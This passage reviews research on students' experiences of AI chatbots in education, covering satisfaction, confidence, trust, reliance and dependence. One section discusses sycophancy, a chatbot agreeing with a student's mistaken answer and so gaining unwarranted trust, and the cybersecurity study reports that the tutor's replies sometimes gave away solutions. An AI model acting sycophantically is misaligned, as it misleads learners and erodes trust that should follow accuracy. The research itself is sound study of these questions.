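Students' comments show that they interpreted "student experience" in different ways. Some wrote that AI had explained concepts they hadn't understood. Others were glad to spend less time on textbooks and more with friends, which is a real benefit but has little to do with learning. A few said AI kept them company, while some dissatisfied students felt it encouraged people to study alone. When asked directly about loneliness, 21% said AI made them less lonely and 20% said it made them lonelier.

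Students were almost evenly divided on whether AI helps them learn. They could tick any number of reasons for and against using it, and only 19% ticked that they learn more with it, while 20% ticked that they will learn more without it. Far more said that they used it to improve the quality of their work (47%) or to save time (45%). Both are judgements of usefulness, and the first is about the work students hand in. Students who felt worse off commonly complained of losing skills, and one wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all."

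Students at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, seem more content. *Students' love-hate relationship with AI* (Brouet, 2026) summarizes a survey that student delegates ran the previous winter, with 359 replies. Over 90% used AI for coursework. About three quarters of these users found it effective for explaining course material, and two thirds for help with weekly homework problems. Mathematics students were warier than computer science students. Students were asked whether AI works for a purpose, so their answers can't show whether they understood the mathematics afterwards. The article also warns that students who say they use AI to learn may not be doing it well.

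Students can gain experience with AI without coming to value it more. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (Gerard, Macleod and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,314 survey responses from students at Ulster University, collected each February from 2024 to 2026. On a five-point scale, students' reported experience with tools like ChatGPT rose by 0.39 over the two years, but their agreement that AI has value in education fell by 0.28 between 2025 and 2026. Agreement that such tools *could* be beneficial stayed about the same, so students may still see AI's potential but be less impressed with how it is used in practice. Each year's sample was recruited separately, so part of the change may reflect differences in who responded.

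Students' praise for course chatbots is often modest and specific. Kremantzis, Jin and colleagues (2026) put chatbots into three course units at the University of Bristol and held eight focus groups with 27 students, some from similar units without a chatbot. Students liked being able to ask where something was instead of searching through web pages, handbooks and emails, and to ask "obvious" questions they might hesitate to take to a lecturer. They still went to the lecturer about difficult concepts. Ratings of individual answers showed a similar pattern, with 81.3% positive for answers about deadlines and 48.8% for answers about assessed work.

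The same feature can please one student and upset another. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), 36 school students described working with the chatbot. Eighteen valued its immediate feedback, and 16 its friendly interface. Eleven said it made them anxious, mostly because it always suggested another revision and they felt their work would never be "good enough". A question about whether the feedback was useful could easily have missed this anxiety.

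### Fear of accusation, unfairness and guilt

The most common reason British students gave for avoiding AI was fear that their university would accuse them of cheating. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 42% gave this reason, down from 53% a year earlier. Some students who worry about this don't use AI to write at all. One reported a "constant worry" that detection software would flag essays written without AI, and another avoided certain words for the same reason. Chatbots can therefore make students feel worse off even if they have never used one, and a survey limited to users would leave these students out.

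One reason, given by 19%, was that AI use is unfair to students who do without it. In the comments, a few said that classmates were getting higher marks for work they had not done. Others complained that universities had responded by making exams and assignments harder for everyone. Students can think that chatbots harm a course and still think highly of what they do for the person using them.

Guilt is harder to count, partly because it wasn't on the list of reasons that British students could tick. Some comments in the EPFL survey come close to expressing it. One student wanted to avoid AI because of its energy use, but feared taking much longer to understand the mathematics without it, and asked whether it was worth sticking to those values. Another would rather look things up than ask ChatGPT, if there were time. Both sound more like they are acting against their own preferences than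 confessing to cheating. In *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026), 89% of the students surveyed said that the course chatbot had enhanced their exam experience, but several worried about dependency or about losing the motivation to learn deeply. Surveys probably understate guilt more than they understate fear of accusation, because guilt also leads students to hide their use, while they can report that fear without admitting anything.

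### Do students know how much they have learned?

Contractor and Reyes could compare students' beliefs with a measured effect. About a week after the learning session, students took the ten-question test without the chatbot. Right afterwards, the researchers asked them how many questions they had got right, and then how many they would have got right if they had been in the other lab, where students who had worked with AI would have gone without it and the rest would have had it. The difference between the two answers is the effect a student believes AI has.

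Students who had worked without AI thought it would have added 25.5 percentage points to their score, or about two and a half questions out of ten. Students from the lab that allowed AI thought it had added 3.0 points. The measured effect was 3.9 points, though the data are compatible with an effect of about zero to eight points.

The overestimate seems to come from students not having done this particular task with a chatbot. General inexperience with chatbots is an unlikely cause, since more than 80% of students at the college used AI. Another possibility is that students who have just struggled through a test like the idea that a better tool would have helped. The AI lab's average estimate was accurate, but that doesn't mean each student in it judged well. Many answered that AI had made no difference, which was correct for the roughly 30% of the lab who had never opened ChatGPT. The AI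 lab estimated the benefit to other people at 11.2 points, nearly four times what they claimed for themselves.

Students also misjudged their own knowledge, but here they underestimated it. Both groups guessed that they had answered about 37% or 38% of the questions correctly, but the average was 51%. On the day of the learning session, students without AI raised their rating of their own knowledge from 1.6 to 4.8 out of 10. Students with AI raised theirs by almost the same amount, although they had learned more and scored 7.2 points higher on the test that followed.

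On average, the 704 participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also predicted lower scores than they got on a six-question final test, whether or not they had worked with AI beforehand. Those who had worked without AI guessed 0.93 questions too low and those who had used an ordinary assistant guessed 0.53 too low, but the differences among the study's five groups could be due to chance.

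### Confidence, credit and blame

Other experiments suggest that AI makes students more confident. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) randomly assigned 342 undergraduates at a university in Anhui, China, to three groups. Each student answered 24 multiple-choice questions on logic, data interpretation and the credibility of claims, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. One group then confirmed or changed its answers without AI. A second consulted ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, before confirming or changing its answers. A third consulted ChatGPT and then answered three short questions, which asked for their own reason for the answer, which part of the explanation had evidence behind it, and what would make them reject it.

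Confidence rose by 1.5 points among students working alone, 8.9 among those with ChatGPT, and 5.6 among those with ChatGPT and the reflection questions. Answers also improved with ChatGPT, so it doesn't seem to have merely inflated students' confidence. Students working alone ended up 65.8% correct and 68.4% confident on average, compared with 72.4% and 76.1% for those with ChatGPT. Confidence exceeded accuracy by similar amounts in the two groups, 2.6 and 3.7 points. Students who also had the reflection questions were slightly underconfident, at 75.1% correct and 72.3% confident.

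After learning whether an answer was right, students rated from 1 to 7 how far it was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. People often take credit for successes and blame failures on something else, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Ren measured it with an index:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(I_{r} - E_{r}) + (E_{w} - I_{w})\right]$$

$I$ is the average rating for ability and effort, and $E$ is the average for AI advice and task difficulty. The subscript $r$ marks ratings given after right answers, and $w$ marks those given after wrong ones. For example, a student might rate ability and effort 5 each, AI advice 5 and difficulty 4 after right answers, so $I_r$ is 5 and $E_r$ is 4.5. After wrong answers, she rates ability and effort 4 each and leaves the other two ratings unchanged, so $I_w$ is 4 and $E_w$ is 4.5. Her index is ½ (0.5 + 0.5)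 = 0.5.

Answering three short reflection questions before each final answer made students who had used ChatGPT share credit and blame more evenly. Their average index was 0.42 with ChatGPT alone and 0.21 with the questions added. Both values are small on a seven-point scale, but the difference was statistically significant. The questions added about 18 seconds per task. This result does not show that chatbots make students more self-serving, because the index means something else for students who worked alone and had no AI advice to credit or blame.

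Some of Ren's published figures are inconsistent. ChatGPT's advice was wrong on about a third of tasks, and students followed the wrong advice 62% of the time. Students could have got 72% of all tasks right only if their final answers matched ChatGPT's on at least 80% of them, but the reported figure is 59%. The paper doesn't show which number is wrong, so the confidence results need to be repeated before anyone relies heavily on them.

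Confidence and performance diverged more sharply among medical students. In a case study, Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which students diagnosed virtual patients with no added support, with feedback from lecturers, with an AI tool, or with both the tool and feedback. Students who used the tool without feedback scored lowest but felt most confident, while those who had both did best. The tool, Isabel Clinical Educator, is a diagnostic aid, not a chatbot. Stephenson and Armstrong don't report the scores or the number of students, so the size of the gap is unknown.

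*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (Yong, Estey and Nacenta, 2026) found a similar mismatch with an actual chatbot. Twelve second-year computing students in Canada each studied three algorithms topics, one with Microsoft's Copilot, one with an animation tool and one with a human tutor. Students' belief in their own ability rose more with Copilot than with the tutor, but their quiz results were best after the tutor and worst after Copilot. They ranked the tutor first when asked which they preferred, though the tutor was one of the researchers, whom they may not have wanted to offend. With only twelve students, the results are suggestive at most.

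### Why the findings disagree

The studies compared AI with different things and asked students to judge different things.

| Study | AI compared with | What students judged | Their judgement with AI | Their results with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Web search | Knowledge of a topic | No higher | Higher, tested without AI |
| Ren | Working alone | Certainty about one answer | Higher | Higher, with AI's help |
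| Medical students in Stephenson and Armstrong | Cases alone, lecturer feedback | Confidence in diagnosis | Highest | Lowest |
| Yong and colleagues | Human tutor, animation | Ability in algorithms | Rose more than with tutor | Lowest, tested without AI |

The rise in confidence in China is compatible with the flat self-ratings in Vermont, because students can be surer of an answer without believing they have learned more. A student who checks an answer with a chatbot that is usually right has good reason to feel surer of it, even if they know no more about logic than before.

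The comparison group probably matters too. A tutor or lecturer points out mistakes, which can lower students' confidence while improving their work. A search engine doesn't give this feedback. AI may therefore look worse than a human teacher for results but better for confidence, and better than Google for results but no different for confidence. This would explain most of the table, but not why medical students with the AI tool did worse than those who had only the cases and no feedback. Rakesh Patel, one of the researchers, thinks the students lacked the experience to ask the tool the right questions and relied on it too heavily.

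Students' general ratings of their own competence may be weaker guides than any of these judgements. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students rated their knowledge of generative AI and how well they monitor their own thinking, then used a chatbot on a science task. Neither rating predicted how carefully they used the chatbot or how well they did.

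## Trust: whether students believe the answers

A student can find a chatbot useful without believing its answers. She might ask it for an essay outline, because a bad outline is easy to fix, but never rely on it for a date or a reference. Trust matters when she can't easily tell whether an answer is right.

### Trust and calibrated trust

Researchers who study students' trust in AI often borrow their terms from engineering. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. By this definition, students have little need for trust when they can check an answer within seconds or don't care whether it is wrong.

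On this definition, trust is an attitude, while reliance is what the student does with the answer. Circumstances can keep people from relying on something they trust. For example, a machine operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because starting it takes too long. Some definitions make the distinction less clear. Pitts and Motamedi quote one that defines trust as a student's *willingness* to rely on an AI system. A survey that measures trust this way will almost inevitably find that trust and reliance are correlated.

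People can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a faulty navigation system too much and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill workers trusted automatic controllers too little to benefit from them.

A student's trust can also be right on average but wrong for each task. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of definitions right but only 65% of citations. A student who expects 80% of both will check too many definitions and too few citations. Lee and See would call this low specificity, because her trust doesn't distinguish between the chatbot's functions.

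Shang (2026), in *The psychology of learning with generative AI in foreign language education*, applies the same standard to language learners, who should adjust their reliance to the particular response and the demands of the task. But students who recognize that an answer needs checking may still not check it, and may hand in a citation they doubt.

### What questionnaires ask

In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students got a chatbot's recommendations on programming tasks and rated their trust in AI in general and in that chatbot on separate scales. The general scale had three items, on whether AI is dependable, reliable for coding help and clear in explaining programming concepts. The chatbot scale had four, on whether its advice was reliable, its explanations trustworthy, its recommendations dependable and the chatbot helpful in solving problems. Helpfulness is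 close to usefulness, and this kind of overlap may be one reason Pitts and Motamedi found the two scales hard to tell apart.

These scales measure trust in the tool. Researchers have to ask about individual answers to learn whether a student believes a particular line of code. Trust in the same tool also varies between tasks. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students in the UK and interviewed four. Students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarizing and least for entertainment and producing citations.

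Confidence in ChatGPT's referencing was the strongest correlate of overall trust, even though its references are known to be unreliable. Bouyzourn and Birch interpret this as automation bias, a tendency to accept what a machine produces without enough scrutiny. A simpler explanation may be that most students trust ChatGPT to summarize, so their answers about citations separate enthusiasts from skeptics better than their answers about summarizing do.

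Students also have to trust whoever supplies the chatbot. A student may believe a course chatbot's explanation of inflation but hesitate to type "I haven't started the assignment" in case the lecturer reads it. *Psychological Factors Influencing University Students' Trust in AI-Based Learning Assistants* (2025) lists this worry about monitoring, along with uncertainty about plagiarism rules and a lack of guidance, and argues that clear policies may help. With a general chatbot, the supplier is a company. In *A Meta-synthesis of nursing students' experiences with generative artificial intelligence-assisted learning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 qualitative studies, one nursing student who had typed patient cases into an AI tool asked, "where does all that information actually go?"

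A questionnaire alone cannot measure calibration, because calibration depends on how often the chatbot is right. Bu and Li (2026), in *Trust calibration and perceived developmental gains in university students' collaboration*, surveyed 642 students. Those who reported better-calibrated trust also reported more checking, comparing and rewriting, and greater gains from using AI. But all of these measures are self-reports, and students may be wrong about how well they know when to doubt a chatbot.

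### A semester with a cybersecurity tutor

Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, combined a question about trust with interaction logs from a 15-week online course at an American public university in spring 2025. Students broke into deliberately vulnerable computer systems to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and submitted it for credit. The course had 396 of these challenges, which made up 80% of the grade.

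The study included the 309 of 720 enrolled students who agreed to share their logs, used the course's tutor at least once and filled in a survey at the end. Sixteen of them said they had never used the tutor, although the logs showed they had, so the survey analysis covers the other 293. The study leaves out students who never used the tutor, and some of them may have avoided it because they distrusted it.

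The tutor, SENSAI, was a coaching chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and had no access to the solutions. With each message, it received the student's latest saved file and recent commands. Students may have been more cautious because the tutor was instructed to send them to an online forum when in doubt, and because teaching assistants explained the limitations of such systems at the start of the semester.

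Students sent 142,526 messages in 25,261 conversations, each made up of everything one student wrote about one challenge. Two researchers coded 4,000 messages, with a final kappa of 0.84. GPT-5.2 then labeled the full set and matched the human labels about as well as the researchers matched each other (0.82). About 35% of messages asked the tutor to check or fix something, and 3.5% asked for the complete solution.

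Just over half of the conversations had three messages or fewer, and the researchers classed these as Short. They sorted the other 11,692 with a mixture hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assumes each message reflects a goal researchers can't observe directly, such as finding a way to begin or testing an idea. The model estimates how students move from one goal to another, then groups conversations with similar movements. Two groups fitted the data best, and the researchers called them Reactive and Proactive.

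In Reactive conversations, students tended to begin with general confusion and then get caught in loops. One student asked the tutor to check a file, asked how to make the suggested change, reported "its not working", and then went through much the same cycle again. In Proactive conversations, students tended to begin with a specific question and move between testing, writing code and asking why something worked. One student worked out that an invisible line ending was spoiling a password, then asked how to put the password into a file without it. About 26% of Reactive conversations included a request for the whole solution, compared with 12% of Proactive ones.

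The groups aren't cleanly separated, since the model assigned only about three quarters of the conversations to a group with at least 70% certainty. Students finished the challenge in 90.7% of Proactive and 87.5% of Reactive conversations, but within any single module that gap could be due to chance.

In the survey, students rated seven statements on a five-point scale.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
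|---|---|
| Its responses were easy to understand | 64.8% |
| It helped me understand concepts | 55.6% |
| It helped me complete challenges | 51.5% |
| It helped me find and fix bugs | 49.1% |
| It was easy to think of useful prompts | 47.8% |
| It helped when I was lost or unsure | 46.4% |
| I can trust the information it gives me | 40.6% |

The remaining 59% include students who chose "neutral", so not all of them distrusted the tutor. Trust was significantly lower than the two ratings for ease of use. The researchers did not test trust against the four ratings for helpfulness, the lowest of which was only about six points higher.

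Students can get help from an AI tutor they don't fully trust when its suggestions are easy to test. In written comments, students in this course most often mentioned the tutor as a source of direction, and 119 of the 169 mentions were positive. A student can try a suggested first step and see whether it works without first believing that it will.

Errors were also a minor reason why students stopped using the tutor or used it less. Of the 168 who did so, 77 said it was bad at harder challenges, 28 said it repeated itself, and 20 mentioned wrong or misleading information.

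The researchers then linked the survey to the logs. They calculated the share of each student's longer conversations that was Proactive and compared it with the student's ratings using a rank correlation, which measures whether students who rank high on one measure also tend to rank high on the other. Students who worked more proactively tended to trust the tutor less (correlation −0.23, 289 students). The tendency is weak, with one ranking accounting for about 5% of the variation in the other, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the other six ratings was significantly related to how proactively students worked.

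Tompkins and colleagues conclude that the poor ratings reflect the tutor's limitations, since students who used it well were no happier with it than those who used it badly. That seems right for helpfulness, but the lower trust has several possible explanations. Students who test their own ideas may catch more of the tutor's mistakes, or students who doubt it from the beginning may do more of the work themselves. Students who know more about computers may both catch more mistakes and do more of the work themselves.

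Trusting people are not necessarily careless. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53% of its failures, while low scorers noticed 19%.

The study also does not show whether 40.6% was too low, because the researchers did not score the tutor's replies for accuracy. They examined its last reply in 379 conversations to see how much of the answer it gave away, and 15% of those replies contained a solution.

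### Trusting one source and asking another

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, argue that students' trust and reliance can diverge completely. They interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students compared pairs of short explanations from electrical engineering, a subject they knew a little about. In each pair, one explanation came from human sources such as Khan Academy, a free teaching website, and the other from an AI system working from the same material. Some explanations were deliberately wrong and repeated common student mistakes.

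At first the students saw the explanations without labels. Then they saw them labelled as human or AI, correctly in one round and with the labels swapped in another. Each time, they picked the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence from 0 to 10 and thought aloud.

When they talked about their studies, the students said they trusted teaching assistants, who knew the subject and where people struggle. But they seldom asked them, for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They trusted AI less, and one called it "terrible at math". They used it anyway, because it was available at two in the morning and nobody would judge them. One admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how competent a source seems, while reliance depends on how easy it is to ask and how embarrassing, so the two may operate independently.

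The claim about reliance is based on what eight people said about their habits, as there were no logs of what they did. So few interviews can show that the same person can hold this combination of attitudes, but not how many students do.

"Reliance" here means turning to a source for help. The student who felt they used AI too much also said, "I can check it privately". Someone who often asks a chatbot questions and checks the answers depends on it for information, but not to judge whether that information is true. If reliance meant accepting answers unchecked, the gap between trust and reliance might be much smaller.

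The cybersecurity survey partly supports Pal and colleagues. Most students who had used both rated the tutor worse than the human teaching assistants, and 61% found it worse at clearing up confusion. When they compared the two in their own words, 25 praised the tutor's availability and eight liked that it didn't judge them. But more than half of the students stopped or cut down their use, so availability alone wasn't enough to sustain it.

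Larger surveys seem to contradict the interviews. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism* (Lan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports a survey of 538 undergraduates in Fujian, China, in late 2025. Students who trusted conversational AI more also used it more, with a correlation of 0.68. Pitts and Motamedi found a weaker connection among 229 American students. Trust had no significant direct link to the intention to use chatbots, only an indirect one through other ratings such as usefulness.

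If the 538 respondents had been a random sample, the true correlation would probably be between about 0.63 and 0.72. But the researchers recruited whoever they could reach through WeChat and a survey website, and a larger sample of the same kind would have the same problem. Both surveys are also cross-sectional (students answered everything at one time), so trust may lead to use, use may build trust, or enthusiasm for technology may raise both.

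The interviews and surveys can both be right because the surveys compare students with one another, while the interviews compare the sources each student uses. For example, three students might rate their trust in AI at 2, 3 and 4 out of 5 and use it three, five and eight times a week, respectively. All three might rate their trust in their teaching assistant at 5 but ask her only once a month. The students who trust AI more use it more, as in the surveys, but each student uses AI more than the teaching assistant despite trusting it less, as in the interviews.

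The surveys therefore suggest that trust and reliance are related, though convenience may still outweigh trust in some cases. If embarrassment keeps students out of office hours, making teaching assistants even more competent won't bring them in.

### The work of checking

A student who only half trusts a chatbot has to check its answers. Suppose a nursing student asks for a care plan for a patient with heart failure. She has to notice which statements could be wrong, such as a fluid limit or a drug's side effects, check each against a reliable source, and decide whether any discrepancy is an error or a difference in local practice. The less she knows about heart failure, the harder it is to see which statements need checking.

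Students in the studies that Du and colleagues reviewed found it tiring to check ChatGPT's answers. One said they had to verify its information "all the time", but "when the teacher tells us, we accept it as true." A postgraduate felt awkward because they could never be sure of the content, and another wanted someone to verify it. Students who had used AI to write care plans said the plans looked complete but contained little about the individual patient, so they had to revise them heavily.

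Checking a chatbot's work can use up much of the time the chatbot saves. If a student needs 40 minutes to write a summary, and a chatbot writes it in one minute but checking takes 30, she saves nine minutes instead of the 39 she would save without checking.

Some answers are easier to check than others. Programmers can run code, and cybersecurity students know they have succeeded when they find the flag, but someone with a list of references has to look up each one. Bouyzourn and Birch conclude that trust in ChatGPT depends partly on how easily students can verify its work. In the interviews by Pal and colleagues, students said citations would make them more willing to trust AI. Citations make checking easier, but they may also reassure students who never open them.

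Checking AI answers can also be a good way to learn. In one reviewed study, nursing students in a group used different AI tools on the same case and got different answers. They went back to the case and the textbook to work out which answer was more reasonable.

The review does not show how often students check the answers. Its studies had between 8 and 99 participants and recorded what students said about their experiences. Students may also say they verify everything because they expect researchers to want that answer.

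### Warmth, humanness and agreement

Lan and colleagues also asked which qualities of a chatbot go with trust. Students rated how responsive, warm and human it seemed. Responsiveness had the strongest direct link to trust, with a path coefficient of 0.28. This means that students who rated responsiveness one standard deviation higher rated their trust 0.28 standard deviations higher, if their other ratings were the same. The coefficients for warmth and for seeming human were 0.22 and 0.19.

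Seeming human was much more strongly linked to attachment, a feeling of emotional closeness to the chatbot (0.51), and attachment was linked to trust (0.30). Lan and colleagues think responsiveness works mainly through trust and humanness mainly through attachment. But when the links through attachment are added to the direct ones, the three qualities are about equally related to trust, at 0.32 for responsiveness, 0.31 for warmth and 0.35 for seeming human.

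These figures don't show that students would trust a chatbot more if it were friendlier. The study didn't vary the chatbot's manner, and students who already like a chatbot may describe it as warm. The survey's measure of responsiveness also included support with the task, which is a sensible reason for trust. Warmth is a poor reason, because a wrong answer can be given in a friendly tone. If friendliness raises trust while accuracy stays the same, students who already trusted the chatbot as much as its accuracy justified will trust it too much.

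A humanlike manner can also backfire. *Psychological Factors Influencing University Students' Trust in AI-Based Learning Assistants* warns that users may feel let down when a humanlike system gives generic or insensitive replies. In the review by Du and colleagues, one nursing student typed "this question is too hard" into a case-practice system, which repeated the question, and the student compared it to "arguing with a machine".

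Sycophancy, which is distinct from warmth, is the tendency of language models to go along with what a user seems to believe. Suppose a student writes, "The current is the same in both branches, right?" when the branches have different resistances. A chatbot that agrees confirms a mistake. It may also gain some trust, because students who can't check an answer are likely to judge it partly by whether it fits what they already think.

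Students give chatbots many chances to agree with them. In the cybersecurity logs, students asked the tutor to confirm an approach or an answer in 16,171 messages (11%). Tompkins and colleagues did not record how often it confirmed a wrong one, and Lan and colleagues did not ask about agreement, so neither study can show whether students trust an agreeable chatbot more. Researchers could test the chatbot alone by giving it the same question with a right student answer, a wrong one and none, then comparing its replies. To measure how agreement affects trust, they would need to randomly assign students to a chatbot that agrees with their wrong answers or one that corrects them.

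## Reliance: what students do with the answers

A student can use a chatbot's answer, check it or set it aside, whether or not she trusts it. Reliance is what she does with the answer. It is often confused with three related terms.

A student who asks a chatbot to differentiate a function and copies the result into her homework is relying on the chatbot. If the result is wrong, copying it is overreliance. Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, as people do with calculators and shopping lists. *What the submission does not show* adopts the account of the psychologists Risko and Gilbert, who treat offloading as neutral and often sensible. If the student is solving a physics problem and the derivative is one small step, offloading it leaves her more attention for the physics. If the homework is about derivatives, she has offloaded the work it was meant to make her do.

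Dependence is reliance that has become a habit, so the student finds it hard to work without the chatbot. A student who uses a chatbot every day isn't dependent if she checks what it produces and can still do the work herself.

### Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected

Researchers usually measure reliance by comparing the answers a person accepts with the answers that were right. The method comes from research on machine-assisted decisions. Suppose a chatbot gives a student 100 answers, 90 of them right, and she accepts 95, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones.

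| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Suppose a student gets 100 answers from a chatbot, 90 right and 10 wrong, and accepts 87 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Her overreliance is the share of wrong answers she accepts, 8 / 10 = 80%. Her underreliance is the share of right answers she rejects, 3 / 90, or about 3%. Her overall acceptance rate of 95% looks well matched to the chatbot's 90% accuracy, but she rejects only 2 of the 10 wrong answers.

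Her checking may not have helped. If she had accepted everything, she would have ended up with 10 wrong answers. Instead, she accepted 8 wrong answers and has to answer the 5 rejected questions herself, so she will end up with between 8 and 13 wrong answers. The overreliance rate also becomes erratic as chatbots improve. If 99 of 100 answers are right, the rate can only be 0% or 100%, depending on whether she accepts the one wrong answer.

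The bigger problem is that this measure suits people who need a right decision, such as a doctor reading a scan. A lecturer who sets an exercise already knows the answer and wants the student to learn by finding it. A student who copies 90 correct solutions without reading them has made no mistake by this measure, but she may have learned nothing. If she ignores a correct solution and tries the problem herself, the measure counts that as underreliance, although it is probably what the lecturer wanted.

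Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two views of overreliance in *RelianceScope*. In the first, students rely too much on AI when they fail to filter out wrong output. In the second, which Jin and colleagues hold, students rely too much when they lose control over their own learning and engage with the material in ways that teach them little. To study overreliance in this second sense, researchers have to look at how students work, not just count errors.

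### Nine patterns in a programming lesson

RelianceScope is a method for classifying reliance from students' chat messages and a record of their edits. Jin and colleagues tried it in an introductory web programming course, where students had 20 minutes to build a to-do list application in six small steps using Vue.js, a toolkit for making interactive web pages. A chatbot running on GPT-4o mini had access to their code and the solution, and was instructed not to give them the answer code immediately.

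The researchers divided each student's work into segments. A segment is a run of messages about one piece of knowledge, such as how to add an item to a list, plus the code edits that go with it. They then labeled each segment both for how the student asked and for how the student used the reply.

| Mode | Asking | Using the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Pastes in the instructions, or asks for the code | Pastes the code, retypes it, or reads it and moves on |
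| Active | Asks about a specific error or a specific command | Corrects or customizes the code, or asks what part of it means |
| Constructive | Asks for a hint or an example instead of the full code | Experiments with the code, or writes new code from the explanation |

The researchers combined three ways of asking with three ways of using the reply to get nine patterns. For example, a student can ask a careful question and then paste the answer, or paste in the exercise and then write the code herself with the reply as a guide. When a segment showed signs of more than one mode, they chose the more engaged one, so a single thoughtful follow-up was enough to keep it out of the passive group.

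Even under that generous rule, students were passive in both asking the chatbot and using its answers in 44% of the 427 segments, often pasting the instructions into the chat and the reply into their code. In 46% of segments, they were more engaged in one than in the other, and in the remaining 10% they were equally active or equally constructive in both. Researchers who had only the messages or only the code would therefore misjudge how engaged students were in nearly half of the segments.

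Students who asked in more engaged ways also tended to use the replies in more engaged ways, but the link was weak (0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1). They relied on the chatbot in much the same way whether or not a pretest showed that they already knew the material. Jin and colleagues find this worrying, because students could have shifted effort from what they knew to what they didn't. Yet most students said in a survey that they were careful to limit their use of AI. Some may have meant to be careful without knowing how, since 17 of 91 reported trouble working out what to ask or how to ask it.

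These figures come from 79 logs. The researchers left out 11 more because those students had copied code from elsewhere, presumably from a general chatbot. That makes sense for a study of how students used this chatbot, but the excluded students may have relied on AI more than anyone, so 44% probably understates passive use in the class. The labels are also uncertain. The three researchers who assigned them agreed on 84% of the labels for asking but only 72% of those for using the reply, and these figures aren't corrected for chance agreement.

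The patterns had little clear connection with what students knew afterwards. Each additional segment in which a student asked something specific but used the reply passively was associated with a score about 0.6 points lower on the ten-question test. Each additional segment in which a student asked passively but built something from the reply was associated with a score about 0.4 points higher. The other seven patterns, including the most passive one, had no significant link with scores. It is hard to see why asking a specific question and copying the reply should be worse than pasting in the exercise and copying the reply. The average score was 9 out of 10, so the test could barely separate students who had learned a lot from those who had learned a little. Jin and colleagues say their evidence linking reliance to learning isn't strong.

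### What a submission hides

The *RelianceScope* students worked on one short exercise and tended to keep the same pattern throughout. *What the submission does not show* follows 23 first-year linear algebra students at a teacher education college in Israel across three homework tasks in one semester. They could choose their chatbot, and most chose ChatGPT. They handed in their conversations along with their solutions.

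The researchers sorted 429 prompts by what the student asked the chatbot to do. Students asked it to explain a term in 43% of prompts, to say whether their idea was correct in 28%, and to solve a problem in 26%. But requests to solve a problem appeared in 41 of the 59 conversations (70%). Conversations made up only of such requests were short, with a median of two prompts.

Students used the chatbot differently from task to task. Of the 15 who completed all three tasks, ten changed the kind of request they made most often. When the task was to prove or disprove a claim with little guidance on using the chatbot, 84% of conversations included a request to solve it. When the task came with a list of suggested prompts that promote learning, 67% did, and the typical conversation combined three kinds of request. When students had to explain the steps of a finished proof, most conversations contained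 only one kind of request. The tasks always came in the same order and covered different mathematics, so the change may also reflect the topic or the time of year. Still, the change is evidence against the idea that some students are "delegators" whatever the task.

A lecturer would have little chance of telling from the finished solutions which students had thought about the mathematics. In 17 conversations, students mostly asked the chatbot to solve the problem, and 16 of the resulting submissions were identical or close to its output. In 30 conversations, students mostly asked for explanations or for checks of their own ideas, and 27 of those submissions were also close to its output.

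One student, called Hanna in the study, had to decide whether any square matrix is the sum of an upper and a lower triangular matrix. She asked the chatbot what "matrix decomposition" meant, asked about another unfamiliar term in its reply, and then asked it to judge a conjecture she had made. She asked for the solution only after that, and submitted it with small changes. She had done part of the thinking herself, although her submission looks like delegation.

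Students most consistently handed over the writing up of the solution. *What the submission does not show* therefore argues that researchers should ask which parts of the work a student offloads, rather than whether she offloads it as a whole. Hanna offloaded the solving and the writing, but not working out what the question meant. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the exercise. Mathematics students need to be able to write proofs, so losing practice at it could hurt even a student who understands the idea.

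Students copied the chatbot's answer without any change in 9 of the 17 conversations led by requests to solve the problem, but in only one of the 16 that involved a lot of checking. Students who bring their own ideas to a chatbot may also be more inclined to rework its answers, or they may understand the mathematics better. All the students knew that their teacher would read the conversations, so some may have asked more thoughtful questions than usual.

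### Scales of dependence

Researchers mostly study dependence by asking students to agree or disagree with statements, because logs of a few tasks can't show whether reliance has become a habit. They use varying terms, three of which Liu, Zhuang and Wang (2026) distinguish in *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?* Problematic use has harmful consequences, such as falling grades. Addiction implies clinical symptoms, such as craving. Dependence means giving up one's own thinking to the tool, which over time may weaken the ability to do without it.

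Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence*, surveyed Chinese university students in April and May 2026. They discarded more than half of the 739 questionnaires, some because students had finished in under a minute, and analyzed 360. Students rated seven statements about dependence from 1 to 5, such as "I feel that completing tasks becomes more difficult when I do not use AI." The average was 3.17, slightly above the midpoint.

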